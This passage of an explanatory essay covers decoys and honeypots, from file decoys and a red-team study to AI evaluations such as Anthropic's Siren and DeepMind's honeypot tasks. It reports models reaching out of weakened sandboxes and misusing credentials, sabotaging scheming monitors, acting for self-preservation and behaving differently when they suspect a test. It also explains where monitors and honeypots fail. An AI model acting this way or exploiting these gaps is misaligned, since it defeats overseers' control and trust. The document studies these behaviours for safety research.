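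Some owners set off alarms without opening a decoy themselves. The music folder was the second worst location for false alarms, probably because media players scan it for new songs. Such a scan could set off an alarm even if the student knew which files were decoys.

Intruders also opened more decoys than other visitors did. Ben Salem gave three groups of ten people different reasons to be on a colleague's computer, which held 30 decoys. Those with a malicious task opened nine on average, and those with a harmless or neutral task opened almost none. An alarm set off only after someone opens several decoys would therefore avoid many false alarms and still catch most intruders, though a little later.

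Ben Salem also combined decoys with software that learned how each owner normally searches for files and flagged unusual searches. The search software alone caught every simulated intruder and wrongly flagged 1.12% of the owners' two-minute periods of activity. Also checking for decoy touches in doubtful cases reduced this to 0.77%, with almost no loss of detection. That is still a false alarm about every four hours and twenty minutes of use, or nearly two per working day. Allure Security Technology, a company with exclusive rights to Columbia's patents on the method, later reported a 95% chance of detecting an intruder within 15 minutes, with one false alarm per 40-hour week. At that rate, a large employer would still have thousands of false alarms a week.

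### The Tularosa study

Students and volunteers may be easier to fool than professionals. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, an experiment with 139 red-teamers, who are security professionals who attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses. The analysis covers 123 of them, after exclusions made mostly because of data collection problems and a late start.

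Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but which nobody could break into. Independently, the researchers told about half of the participants that "there may be deception on the network". This gave four groups, one of which was warned but had no decoys.

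| Group | Participants | Average successful attacks reported | Participants who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 2 |

The decoys clearly hindered the participants. Those who faced decoys reported far fewer successful attacks, and 52% of the commands in which they typed a machine's address were aimed at a decoy. The evidence on stolen files is weaker. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call it significant in their discussion section. They also made many comparisons and left out non-significant ones for lack of space, so any single result near the threshold deserves some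 caution.

The decoys worked even better as an alarm. Every participant who faced them touched one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This was partly because half of the machines were decoys, so someone who contacted five machines at random would have had a 97% chance of hitting at least one. With 50 decoys among 5,000 real machines, that chance would be about 5%, although a scan of the whole network would still touch them all.

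The decoys mostly still worked on participants who had been warned. Among those who faced decoys, warned participants touched their first one after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants. The warned group also aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many of them went looking for the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time that way. Only one expert correctly identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

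However, the warning did change what people did after finding a decoy. Of the 30 unwarned participants, 22 tried to log in to at least one, compared with 11 of the 30 warned participants. The researchers see this as a sign that the warned group made less progress, and they found no evidence that it was avoiding the decoys. The difference could also be partly due to caution. A defender who counted only login attempts would have caught 73% of the unwarned group and 37% of the warned group. Counting any contact with a decoy would have caught everyone in both groups.

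The warning alone had no statistically significant effect where there were no decoys, although some participants in that group blamed their failures on decoys. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception". In the earlier pilot studies, according to an account published by USENIX, a computing association, experts who knew that there were decoys became more cautious and avoided machines running an older version of Windows. This didn't help them avoid decoys, because some real machines and some decoys ran each version.

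The participants had only a day for work that many would normally do over a week or more, and they had nothing to lose by setting off an alarm. A criminal with more time and more to lose might behave differently. The warning was also vague, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to be less effective if attackers are told which product the defender uses or where the decoys are.

### When false positives are rare

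Ferguson-Walter and colleagues make the usual claim for honeypots, that decoy alarms have few false positives "by design". Their experiment couldn't test this because everyone on the simulated network was an attacker, so no legitimate user could set off a false alarm.

Ben Salem's first study did test it, in favourable conditions. The owners had planted the decoys themselves and knew what they were for, and the count left out the first hour, when they might still have been moving files around. They still set off 41 alarms in about 52 person-weeks. Less than one a week per person is tolerable for somebody who gets a message saying "you have just opened a decoy" and remembers doing it, but much less tolerable for a security team. If 1,000 employees had 20 decoys each and touched them as often as the students did, the team would receive about 460 false alarms a week. Even if a real intruder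 also set off one alarm every week, only about one alarm in 460 would be correct.

The claim therefore seems to hold for a decoy that honest people and their software never touch. A spare machine on a quiet part of the network may qualify, once its owner has set the alarm to ignore in-house scanners like the one that kept visiting the university's medical-imaging decoy. The claim fails when people or software would come across the decoy during ordinary work. It fails soonest with software that opens everything, such as a backup program, a search indexer, or possibly an AI agent asked to look through all the files in a folder.

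A decoy in that path can still give few false alarms if the alarm responds to something only a dishonest person would do. Landsborough and colleagues describe an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who approved loans. The students could earn a larger commission by improperly referring a customer to a private lender. The researchers mixed in fake loan requests that would pay well if referred. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the improper referrals. Honest bankers also handled the fake requests as part of their job, and did nothing wrong by opening one.

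Honeywords work on the same principle when they have nothing in common with the real password, since an honest user is very unlikely to type one by chance. But a thief who knows the user's other passwords can rule out these honeywords most easily.

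## Siren: Anthropic's test with weakened sandboxes

In Siren, Anthropic's test for agents like the one repairing the backup server, researchers place the bait where an honest agent may well find it during ordinary work. Many agents that try to use it may mean no harm, so the researchers also have to grade what the agents do next.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani built Siren because sandboxes are sometimes insecure in ways that are hard to anticipate. More capable models are better at finding these flaws and can do more serious things once they get out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

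### The scenarios

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes 26 sandboxes with deliberate flaws. They isolate the agent in several common ways, from light restrictions on an ordinary Linux machine to containers and full virtual machines. All 26 run inside a hardened outer sandbox, as in AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, so an agent that escapes the inner one still can't reach a real system.

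The researchers give the agent a routine software development or operations task. Outside the inner sandbox, they place a file, a credential or a simulated internet service that would make the task easier. They never ask the agent to leave the sandbox or tell it that it may, but their instructions do include other kinds of encouragement. Some set a deadline or warn about the consequences of failure. Others give the agent broad authority over its machine, or tell it to search thoroughly and report what it checked.

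According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers combined these elements into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Every model faces the same scenarios, so a difference between two models can't come from easier tasks or vaguer instructions.

The test is less varied than 1,700 scenarios might suggest, because they use only 26 sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios for each. An agent that overlooks a sandbox's flaw in one scenario may well overlook it in most of the other 64. The percentages are therefore precise for these scenarios but a much rougher guide to how agents would behave in a new sandbox.

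Anthropic tested six of its models: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Mythos is its most capable line and Haiku is its smallest. All six ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's products, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

### Reaching outside, use and misaligned use

Anthropic separates three things an agent can do.

- **Reaching outside:** the agent accesses something beyond its sandbox, or tries to.
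- **Use:** the agent actually uses what it found there.
- **Misaligned use:** the agent uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

In the backup server example, the agent has reached outside if it looks through the gap and lists the files on the other side. If it then takes the password and finishes the repair with it, it has used outside material. Whether that is misaligned use depends on the instructions. An agent with authority over the whole machine might reasonably think this authority covered the password. An agent that took a colleague's personal password could not reasonably think it was allowed to if nothing in the task suggested so.

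An agent has to reach something before it can use it, and use it before it can misuse it, so the rates can't rise from one outcome to the next. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was much lower, at 0.6% to 1.6%.

Journalists have reported each range as the result of the test. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, put the largest figure for reaching outside in the headline. WIRED, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), wrote that the same models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6% to 1.6% of the time. The rate in the first article is at least 13 times the rate in the second. Both figures are accurate, but "fell for the honeypot" is a poor description of misaligned use, because an agent that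 reached for the bait and then left it alone also responded to it.

Someone who builds sandboxes should care about whether an agent reaches outside, since a sandbox is supposed to prevent that whatever the agent's reasons. Misaligned use matters more for finding out whether a model will disregard its limits.

Reaching outside would be a very imprecise alarm for misaligned use. In 1,000 of these scenarios, a newer model would reach outside 210 to 320 times and go on to misaligned use in 6 to 16 of those cases. That is a precision of about 2% to 8%, in a test where the bait is always present and always useful. Some of the other alarms may still deserve attention, because an agent that tried to get out and failed never had the chance to misuse anything.

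Misaligned use is a much narrower category, but it depends on a judgement about what a reasonable reading of the task would allow. It excludes cases where an agent intended to exceed its authority but had instructions loose enough to cover what it did. It also includes cases where an agent merely misread clear instructions, so even a high rate of misaligned use isn't proof of bad intent.

### Results by model

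| Models | Reaching outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | At least 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | At least 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The rates of misaligned use come from 杨 and Faisal, who agree on them. The lower limits for the two older models follow from the definitions, since each model must have reached outside the sandbox at least as often as it misused what it found there.

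Mythos 5 misused outside material about as often as the newer models tried to use it at all. In 1,700 scenarios, its rate amounts to roughly 440 cases of misaligned use, compared with between 10 and 27 for each newer model. That gap is too wide to be chance, even if many of the scenarios resemble one another. The differences among the four newer models could be chance, because they amount to only a dozen or so scenarios, a few of which could easily share a sandbox.

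Faisal also reports a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These figures count use, so they aren't directly comparable with either column of the table, but the drop is again more than sevenfold. This makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to Siren's scenarios.

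Anthropic cautions that none of these rates is the probability of an escape in real use, according to 杨. Siren's scenarios combine a weak sandbox, a task that is hard to finish from inside, and something useful within reach. How often a real agent misbehaves depends on how often it meets this combination. A model with a 1% rate of misaligned use would misuse something once in a million tasks if one task in 10,000 had the combination, and once in 10,000 tasks if one in 100 did.

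The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) warns in *When an agent can escape* against taking too much comfort from this. The commentator argues that although the scenarios are artificial, missing credentials, stalled tasks and nearby shortcuts are familiar in real engineering work. That seems right about the temptation, but it leaves open how often a real sandbox also has a weakness that would let an agent escape.

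### What made agents reach outside

Pressure on the agent mattered little. Faisal reports that removing the deadlines and the warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points.

The wording of the task mattered far more. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers removed text that gave the agent broad authority over the machine or told it to search thoroughly. For a model that reaches outside its sandbox in 32% of scenarios, a 24-point drop would cut the rate by three-quarters.

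We would expect this if most of the agents that reached outside were trying to do what they had been asked, with no wish to escape. An agent told to look everywhere will look in more places, just as the students' media players opened decoys because they scanned every folder for music. An agent with authority over its machine may assume that the area beyond the sandbox is part of the machine.

A less charitable reading is that a model that already preferred the shortcut may have taken it more readily because the broad wording gave it an excuse. The rates can't distinguish an agent that sincerely believed it had permission from one that used the wording as an excuse. They do count against the idea that agents reached outside the sandbox mainly because they were desperate to finish.

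### What stating the rules changed

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested ways to reduce the behaviour. The simplest was to add a description of the sandbox to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any task. The description named the type of sandbox and, according to Faisal, listed six rules about its limits. One rule was to stop and say so if the task required something the agent didn't have.

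With this text in place, the models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. These are relative reductions, unlike the point changes above. 杨 reports that the rate fell to about 2% or less for the four newer models.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 points |
| Removing broad authority or orders to search thoroughly | 23 to 26 points lower in five of six models |
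| Adding a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | 7 to 33 points lower |
| Describing the sandbox and its rules | 68% to 96% lower |
| Rules, reporting tool and auto mode together | Down to between 0% and 3.7% |

The size of the reduction suggests that much of the reaching outside happened because the boundaries were unclear. A few sentences stating the sandbox's limits would give a model determined to escape little reason to stop. But a model that wanted to look well behaved would also obey them, and stating the limits in the prompt may itself suggest that someone is checking whether the agent respects them.

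The 34 cases that remain, two per cent of 1,700 scenarios, are more informative than the ones that disappeared. An agent that crosses a boundary nobody has mentioned may have misunderstood its job, but one that crosses it after reading an explicit rule has either ignored the rule or failed to apply it. Both are worrying in a system that runs unattended.

A reporting tool gives the agent an alternative to exploiting a flaw or abandoning the task. Adding the tool lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 33 percentage points. No newer model had a rate that high to begin with, so the largest drop presumably came from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. At least one of them would then have reached outside in a third of scenarios or more without the tool.

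Auto mode is a checker that examines an agent's actions before they run, and Anthropic already uses it in many of its products. Cross reports that it blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96% to 100% of the misaligned cases. These results come from offline replays, in which the checker evaluates commands from completed runs, so they can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked. The checker's usefulness also depends on how many legitimate commands it blocks, just as a decoy's usefulness depends on its false alarms.

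With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1%, or about two scenarios, in Mythos 5. By the rule for trials with no failures, zero in 1,700 would put the true rate below about 0.2% if the scenarios were independent. They aren't, so the actual upper limit is higher. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, and safeguards tend to do better on a test they were tuned on than on a new one.

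Faisal concludes that plain rules "do more than any wall". According to 杨, Anthropic says these measures can't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and repairing it. Anthropic's conclusion is sounder, because people build sandboxes partly to contain models that aren't inclined to follow rules.

### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic hasn't fully established why misaligned use dropped so sharply between Mythos 5 and the newer models. The company gave those newer models extra training meant to make them less likely to break rules during agentic tasks. O'Rahilly told WIRED that this training, which included worked examples and practice environments, "could be a driving factor".

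O'Rahilly also suggested that smarter models may resist temptation better partly because they think before acting. But Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the six models and almost certainly less capable than Mythos 5, had a rate of misaligned use of at most 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Something all four newer models share, most obviously their additional training, explains the difference better than intelligence does.

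Every model read the same instructions, so clearer boundaries can't explain the difference between models, only why each model did better once the prompt stated the rules. The newer models seem to have become much better at leaving outside material alone, but their reluctance to go and look at it hasn't grown as much. They still cross the boundary in a fifth to a third of scenarios when the prompt doesn't say where it is.

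If the training was responsible, it matters how closely the practice environments resembled Siren. A model that practised on many tempting sandboxes may have learned to respect limits in general, or only how to behave in such sandboxes. The separate escape evaluation is some evidence that the model learned the general lesson, but this evidence is limited because that evaluation also concerned agents using material from outside their sandboxes.

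According to claudenews, Anthropic cautions that the newer models may be behaving more carefully because they suspect a test. Siren gives them some grounds for suspicion, since it puts a useful password conveniently just outside a flawed sandbox.

Suppose the newer models would misuse outside material as often as Mythos 5 did if they never suspected a test. For test recognition to explain the drop from 25.8% to between 0.6% and 1.6%, they would have to recognise the test and hold back in 94% to 98% of the scenarios where they would otherwise have misused something.

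In Anthropic's behavioural audit, a separate set of tests, investigators examined the models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. They found such signs in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Siren's scenarios may be easier or harder to recognise as tests, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But the eight-point increase is small compared with the fall in misaligned use from 12.7% to 1.6% or less.

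The newer models' readiness to reach outside the sandbox is also evidence that recognizing the trap doesn't fully explain their behavior. A model that saw the trap from the start and wanted to look trustworthy would probably have stayed inside. But a model could have become suspicious later, when it found a password that was exactly what it needed. That would produce the pattern that became so common, in which models reached outside and then held back.

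Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, either. O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude acts more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If a model treats an obvious test as a harmless puzzle, it might take shortcuts it would otherwise avoid, which would make Siren's rates too high.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that an agent never takes bait it has recognised. Without that assumption, let *r* be the share of scenarios in which the agent recognises the test, *q* its rate of misaligned use when it believes the situation is real, and *s* its rate when it knows it is in a test. The observed rate is then:

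(1 − *r*)*q* + *rs*

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1.1% of Siren's scenarios and recognises 40% of them as tests. If it never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the situations it believes are real. If it misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of the situations it believes are real. Siren's result is compatible with both cases, even though the agent misbehaves less in situations it believes are real in the case where it misbehaves more in recognised tests.

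In a similar case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 9 of 43 test runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models later did much less of this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

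Training probably accounts for most of the improvement in Siren, because it fits the pattern across all four newer models, including the smallest. Recognition of the test could explain that pattern only if it were nearly universal and nearly always led to restraint. It is much harder to say how far the remaining 0.6% to 1.6% would rise or fall if the models did not suspect a test at all.

### What weak walls can show about capability

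Siren tests what a model will do, so its designers made the sandboxes easier to escape than they should be. Other benchmarks, including the one in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measure ability directly by instructing models to escape.

Siren still gives some evidence of ability. An agent that gets out of a flawed sandbox has shown that it can find and use that kind of flaw without being told to look for one. This is a minimum, since a model may be able to do more than it attempted. But getting through a deliberate flaw is no evidence that it could break out of a sandbox without one. Cross's statement that "even well-constrained" models tried to escape misdescribes the test, which used weakened sandboxes, no product safeguards and, in the runs behind the 32% figure, no stated rules.

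The newer models stayed inside in 68% to 79% of scenarios. As with any untouched bait, they may have missed the way out, been unable to use it, or chosen not to. Comparing results under different instructions helps a little to separate these explanations. Removing a grant of authority doesn't make an agent less skilled, so an agent that reached outside with the grant but stayed inside when only the grant was removed was able to get out and chose not to. The effect of removing an order to search thoroughly is harder to interpret, because an agent that searches less also notices less.

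Misaligned use depends less on skill than reaching outside the sandbox does. Finding a way to a password may be difficult, but using it afterwards usually isn't. So when a newer model got hold of outside material and didn't misuse it, lack of ability probably wasn't the reason. The step from reaching outside to misaligned use is therefore the test's best evidence about willingness, although failed attempts to reach outside make that evidence somewhat less clear.

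The overall rates still combine how often a model notices a flaw with how it behaves once it has. If a later model noticed twice as many flaws and behaved the same way each time, its rates of reaching outside and of misaligned use would both double, even though its willingness to break the rules had not changed. O'Rahilly and Kaviani now run Siren on each new Claude model before deployment, to identify concerning behaviour and decide what to address. A higher rate in one of those runs could mean that the new model is less trustworthy, or only that it is better at finding flaws in the sandbox.

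## Google DeepMind's honeypot tasks in its own research code

Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give the company's Gemini models ordinary programming jobs in code that its own alignment researchers use. Some of that code exists to catch misbehaving models, so a model gets a chance to weaken a safeguard because its job is to work on it. Unlike the researchers behind Siren, Krakovna and colleagues add no flaw or false credential.

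This avoids planted bait that looks suspiciously convenient. Sabotage doesn't help with the job, so an honest model has no reason to attempt it. But a model with no motive won't attempt sabotage however well the test works, so the researchers also had to find out whether their tasks would catch a model that did have a motive.

### The tasks

Some of the tasks are code reviews. The model receives a series of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) that improve an internal safety tool. It has to check them, fix any bugs and suggest optimisations, then propose a commit of its own, in which it could introduce a fault. In the other tasks, the model works as a coding agent in a sandbox with a developer's usual tools. It has to do something like add a feature, and could hide damaging changes among the legitimate ones. Everything the models do stays in these test environments, separate from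 the code that Google runs.

One review task involves a scheming monitor, a program that uses a language model to look for signs of scheming in other models' work. The commits replace the monitor's model with a newer version. A model that wanted to escape detection, and realised that this code monitors models like itself, would have a reason to find an excuse to undo the upgrade.

In these tasks, the model has to open the code to do its job, so only sabotage counts against it, just as only an improper referral counted against the student bankers.

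### Why an unprompted hit would be strong evidence

Krakovna and her co-authors argue that if a model sabotages one of these tasks without a prompt encouraging it, this is strong evidence of misalignment, because the design removes most innocent explanations. An agent in Siren may fetch the password because it is trying to be helpful, but weakening a monitor doesn't help complete a code review. Many earlier tests for scheming told the model that it was about to be shut down and left it no harmless option. A model in that position may misbehave because it is following instructions or playing a part in what it takes to be a story. In the honeypot tasks, the model can always do the assigned work without sabotaging anything.

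Suppose, for illustration, that we think there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would sabotage one run in 100. If an aligned model would appear to do so in one run in 10,000, apparent sabotage in a single run raises the chance of misalignment to about 50%. If an aligned model would appear to do so in one run in 200, the chance rises only to about 2%.

The weak point is the word "appear", because honest models write bugs too. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran into this problem when they trained several Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work. Another model, acting as a judge, found flaws that might be sabotage even in the work of benign models, but it never flagged those models when it looked only for clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain.

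So the argument is sound for blatant sabotage, or for a fault the model discussed in its reasoning beforehand, but much weaker for a single subtle bug in a monitor. A competent scheming model would prefer subtle bugs, so the most convincing detections would tend to come from the least careful models.

### No scheming without a prompt

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran the tasks with no added encouragement, with each of two kinds of prompt, and with both kinds together. "Agency" prompts urged the model to think about its own situation or to be more goal-directed. Hidden-goal prompts assigned it a goal, such as legal personhood for language models.

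| Added prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | No scheming by any of the three models |
| Agency only | Scheming with 2 of 10 prompts, and only by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Hidden goal, with or without agency | Models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage |

The first row is the main result. It agrees with Souly and colleagues, who found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models in their simulated laboratory. When no agent takes the bait, the result puts an upper bound on the true rate only for tasks like these, and the tightness of that bound depends on the number of independent runs.

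The second row may be more worrying than the third, because the agency prompts did not give Gemini 3.1 Pro a hidden goal that would explain its scheming. The two agency prompts that led to scheming were both written to increase the model's situational awareness. The model may have some weak preference of its own that affects its behaviour only when it thinks about its position. Alternatively, a prompt telling an AI to reflect on its situation may read like the opening of a story about a rebellious AI. The second explanation seems more likely, because the models schemed more when they assumed that the testers expected them to adopt a goal of self-preservation.

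Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed less encouragement than Gemini 3.0 Pro and was more willing to play a role and take risks. Gemini 3.0 Pro needed a great deal of encouragement and often ignored both the hidden goal and the agency prompt.

### What a supplied motive shows about the bait

A result of zero is informative only if a model could notice and use these opportunities. To check this, Krakovna and colleagues used the prompts to turn Gemini 3.1 Pro into a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it. When given a goal and encouraged to pursue it, the model schemed and sabotaged more often than in the baseline runs on every honeypot task.

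The tasks can therefore catch at least one kind of model with a motive. Because this is the same model with different instructions, a lack of programming skill is unlikely to explain its good behaviour without the prompts. The models also schemed most in the tasks involving the scheming monitor, where a scheming model had the most to gain, as we would expect if they were responding to the opportunity rather than acting out the prompt regardless of the task.

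The check still has gaps, because a prompt that makes a model think about its situation may help it notice what the code is for as well as make it want to interfere. A model with a bad goal of its own but no such prompt might finish the review without realising that the code monitors models like itself. The check is also much weaker for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which often ignores the motive it is given, so the results can't show whether the bait would catch it if it did have a motive. Its clean record is therefore less reassuring than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

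The goal and agency prompts also make the test less realistic. The models rarely showed signs of recognising that they were being tested, and when they did, these prompts were usually the reason. The tasks themselves, which use real code, seldom aroused suspicion. This supports the result from the runs without those prompts, because few models can have behaved well in them because they had voiced a suspicion and held back. The models may still have been able to tell that they were being tested, since the two Claude models that Souly and colleagues examined could distinguish tests from deployment when asked to.

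In the prompted runs, models were more likely to scheme when they assumed that someone was testing their ability to do so, presumably because some of them were trying to give the testers what they seemed to want. A model with a real secret goal would have no reason to please the testers in this way, so the prompted runs may make the honeypots look better at catching schemers than they are.

### Scheming for mechanical pencils

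*AutoHoney*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, goes further in giving models motives. Its researchers built software that generates honeypots automatically, varies their features and evaluates how models respond. They placed these honeypots in four codebases for software in actual use and tested several frontier models. The motive came from the system prompt, planted documentation or other cues in the code. Unlike Krakovna's team, they sometimes planted false material, which they used to create a conflict of goals.

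Three things strongly predicted how often the models schemed: whether they had a goal at all, how intense the threat was, and how broad their task was. Urgency made little difference, as in Siren.

The goal hardly mattered. Models schemed substantially when it was environmental advocacy, library funding or even to "promote mechanical pencils". One explanation is that almost any goal gives a model a reason to avoid oversight, because the model can no longer pursue the goal once its developers have corrected it. This is the usual argument for worrying about instrumental goals, and the result fits it well. But no developer has trained a model to care deeply about mechanical pencils, so the result also fits another explanation, that models adopt whatever goal a prompt gives them and follow it too far, in which case the scheming rate largely measures obedience.

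Apollo Research has probably thought about this problem longer than any other organisation. Its *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) explains that Apollo's tests originally gave models a strongly worded goal, which was meant to override their own inclinations so that the tests measured capability alone. This only partly worked. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be better at seeing that scheming would help, or only more willing to do it. Any scheming at all proves some basic ability, but beyond that, capability and willingness are hard to separate.

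Apollo considers only one of its settings a clean measurement of propensity. In that setting, the model has an incentive to underperform on purpose, and the testers give it no goal. If it still underperforms deliberately, the inclination must have come from training. The unprompted honeypot runs have the same advantage.

Apollo's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4 shows that prompted and unprompted behaviour can differ greatly. The released version schemed about half as often as an earlier version when the testers stated a goal without emphasis or gave none. With a strongly worded goal, the two versions did not differ significantly. Testing only with strongly worded goals would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Such testing could also miss a model starting to scheme more often without prompting, if its prompted rate stayed the same.

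### Trained motives are easier to catch

A motive given in a prompt is a poor imitation of one acquired in training. The prompt states the goal explicitly at the start of the task, and the model may treat it as one more instruction. A model that had developed the goal in training might never state it, pursue it only in rare circumstances, and have learned to hide it. Researchers have tried to imitate such a model more closely by training the motive in, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their saboteurs.

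They set up a blind test of the kind of audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A human auditor, working with an automated one, received three saboteurs and two benign models and had two hours to tell them apart. The human auditor identified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company at over 97%. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples for the other two, but they got lost in its summary of roughly 2,100 conversations per audit.

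The automated auditor's result is impressive, but the saboteurs were in some ways easy to catch. Nobody had trained them to conceal what they were doing. The auditor also got some of them to state their intentions, using techniques that may work only on models trained the way these were. Treutlein and colleagues don't think the outcome depended on those statements, because the auditor also found open sabotage by all three.

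*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the training method matters. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method, and had an automated investigator try to identify each model's hidden behaviour.

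For models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the investigator succeeded in about 40% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 87% with the best extra tool. The same tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all once these had also received the more effective training against confessing. Since the hidden behaviours were the same 14 in each case, the 87% detection rate depends as much on how the researchers made the models as on how good the tool is.

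The same must be true of honeypots, though the error could go in either direction. The detection rate will look too high if a model that is merely playing along with a prompt sabotages more openly than a real schemer would, and too low if the model takes little notice of the prompt, as Gemini 3.0 Pro often did. Overestimating the detection rate seems more dangerous, because it would lead a developer to trust a clean result too much.

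### Role-play and overeagerness in Gram

The honeypot tasks are realistic but cover a narrow range of situations. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) gives up some realism to cover a wider range. In its 17 scenarios, an auditor language model simulates a workplace with users, files and tools, and a Gemini model works in it as an agent. In some scenarios, a misaligned AI would have a reason to protect itself or seek power. In others, sabotage could help the agent do a legitimate job, but in a way the user clearly wouldn't want.

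Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs when the auditor had instructions only to simulate the setting and observe. When the auditor instead tried to provoke misbehaviour, the rate rose to as much as 8%. If a model's rate rose from 3% to 8%, roughly five of every eight incidents would result from the added pressure.

An average across 17 scenarios can also hide differences between them. A rate of 2.5% could mean that the model misbehaves in 2.5% of runs in every scenario, or that it does so in more than 40% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 16. The first would suggest a general tendency, while the second would suggest something odd about one scenario.

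Lindner and colleagues trace many of the incidents to what they call overeagerness, which takes two forms. In excessive role-play, a Gemini model correctly identifies the scenario as fictional and then behaves as it predicts the misaligned AI in such a story would. In excessive goal-seeking, the agent pursues its assigned goal so hard that it ignores unstated limits that any sensible employee would understand.

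Both are false positives if the aim is to detect scheming, because neither requires a secret goal that the model carries from one task to the next. Sabotage tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, so much of the 2% to 3% seems to have come from how they staged the test. This also supports the honeypot tasks, which use real code and, in the unprompted runs, no nudges.

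The two forms of overeagerness aren't equally harmless. A model that misbehaves only in obvious fiction may never do so at work, but one that ignores unstated limits will probably ignore them in real jobs too, and this tendency appears to grow stronger as models become more capable. Flagging the second kind of model as dangerous is correct, even though the motive attributed to it is wrong.

### When a single sentence sets off the behaviour

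Lindner and colleagues used another AI agent to investigate why a model had misbehaved. The agent rebuilt the scenario in a fixed form, confirmed that the misbehaviour recurred, and then changed one element at a time.

In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it, and it sometimes acted to preserve itself. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sabotage fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing phrases that described the model as a powerful AI in a sandboxed environment reduced the rate further.

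The sentence about wiping weights made the scene more melodramatic, which might invite role-play, but it also gave the model a reason to defend itself. We would therefore expect sabotage to drop without that sentence whether the model was role-playing or cared about its own survival, so the drop doesn't show that the original 6.2% was an artefact of the wording. The phrases about a powerful AI are better evidence of role-play because they contain no threat.

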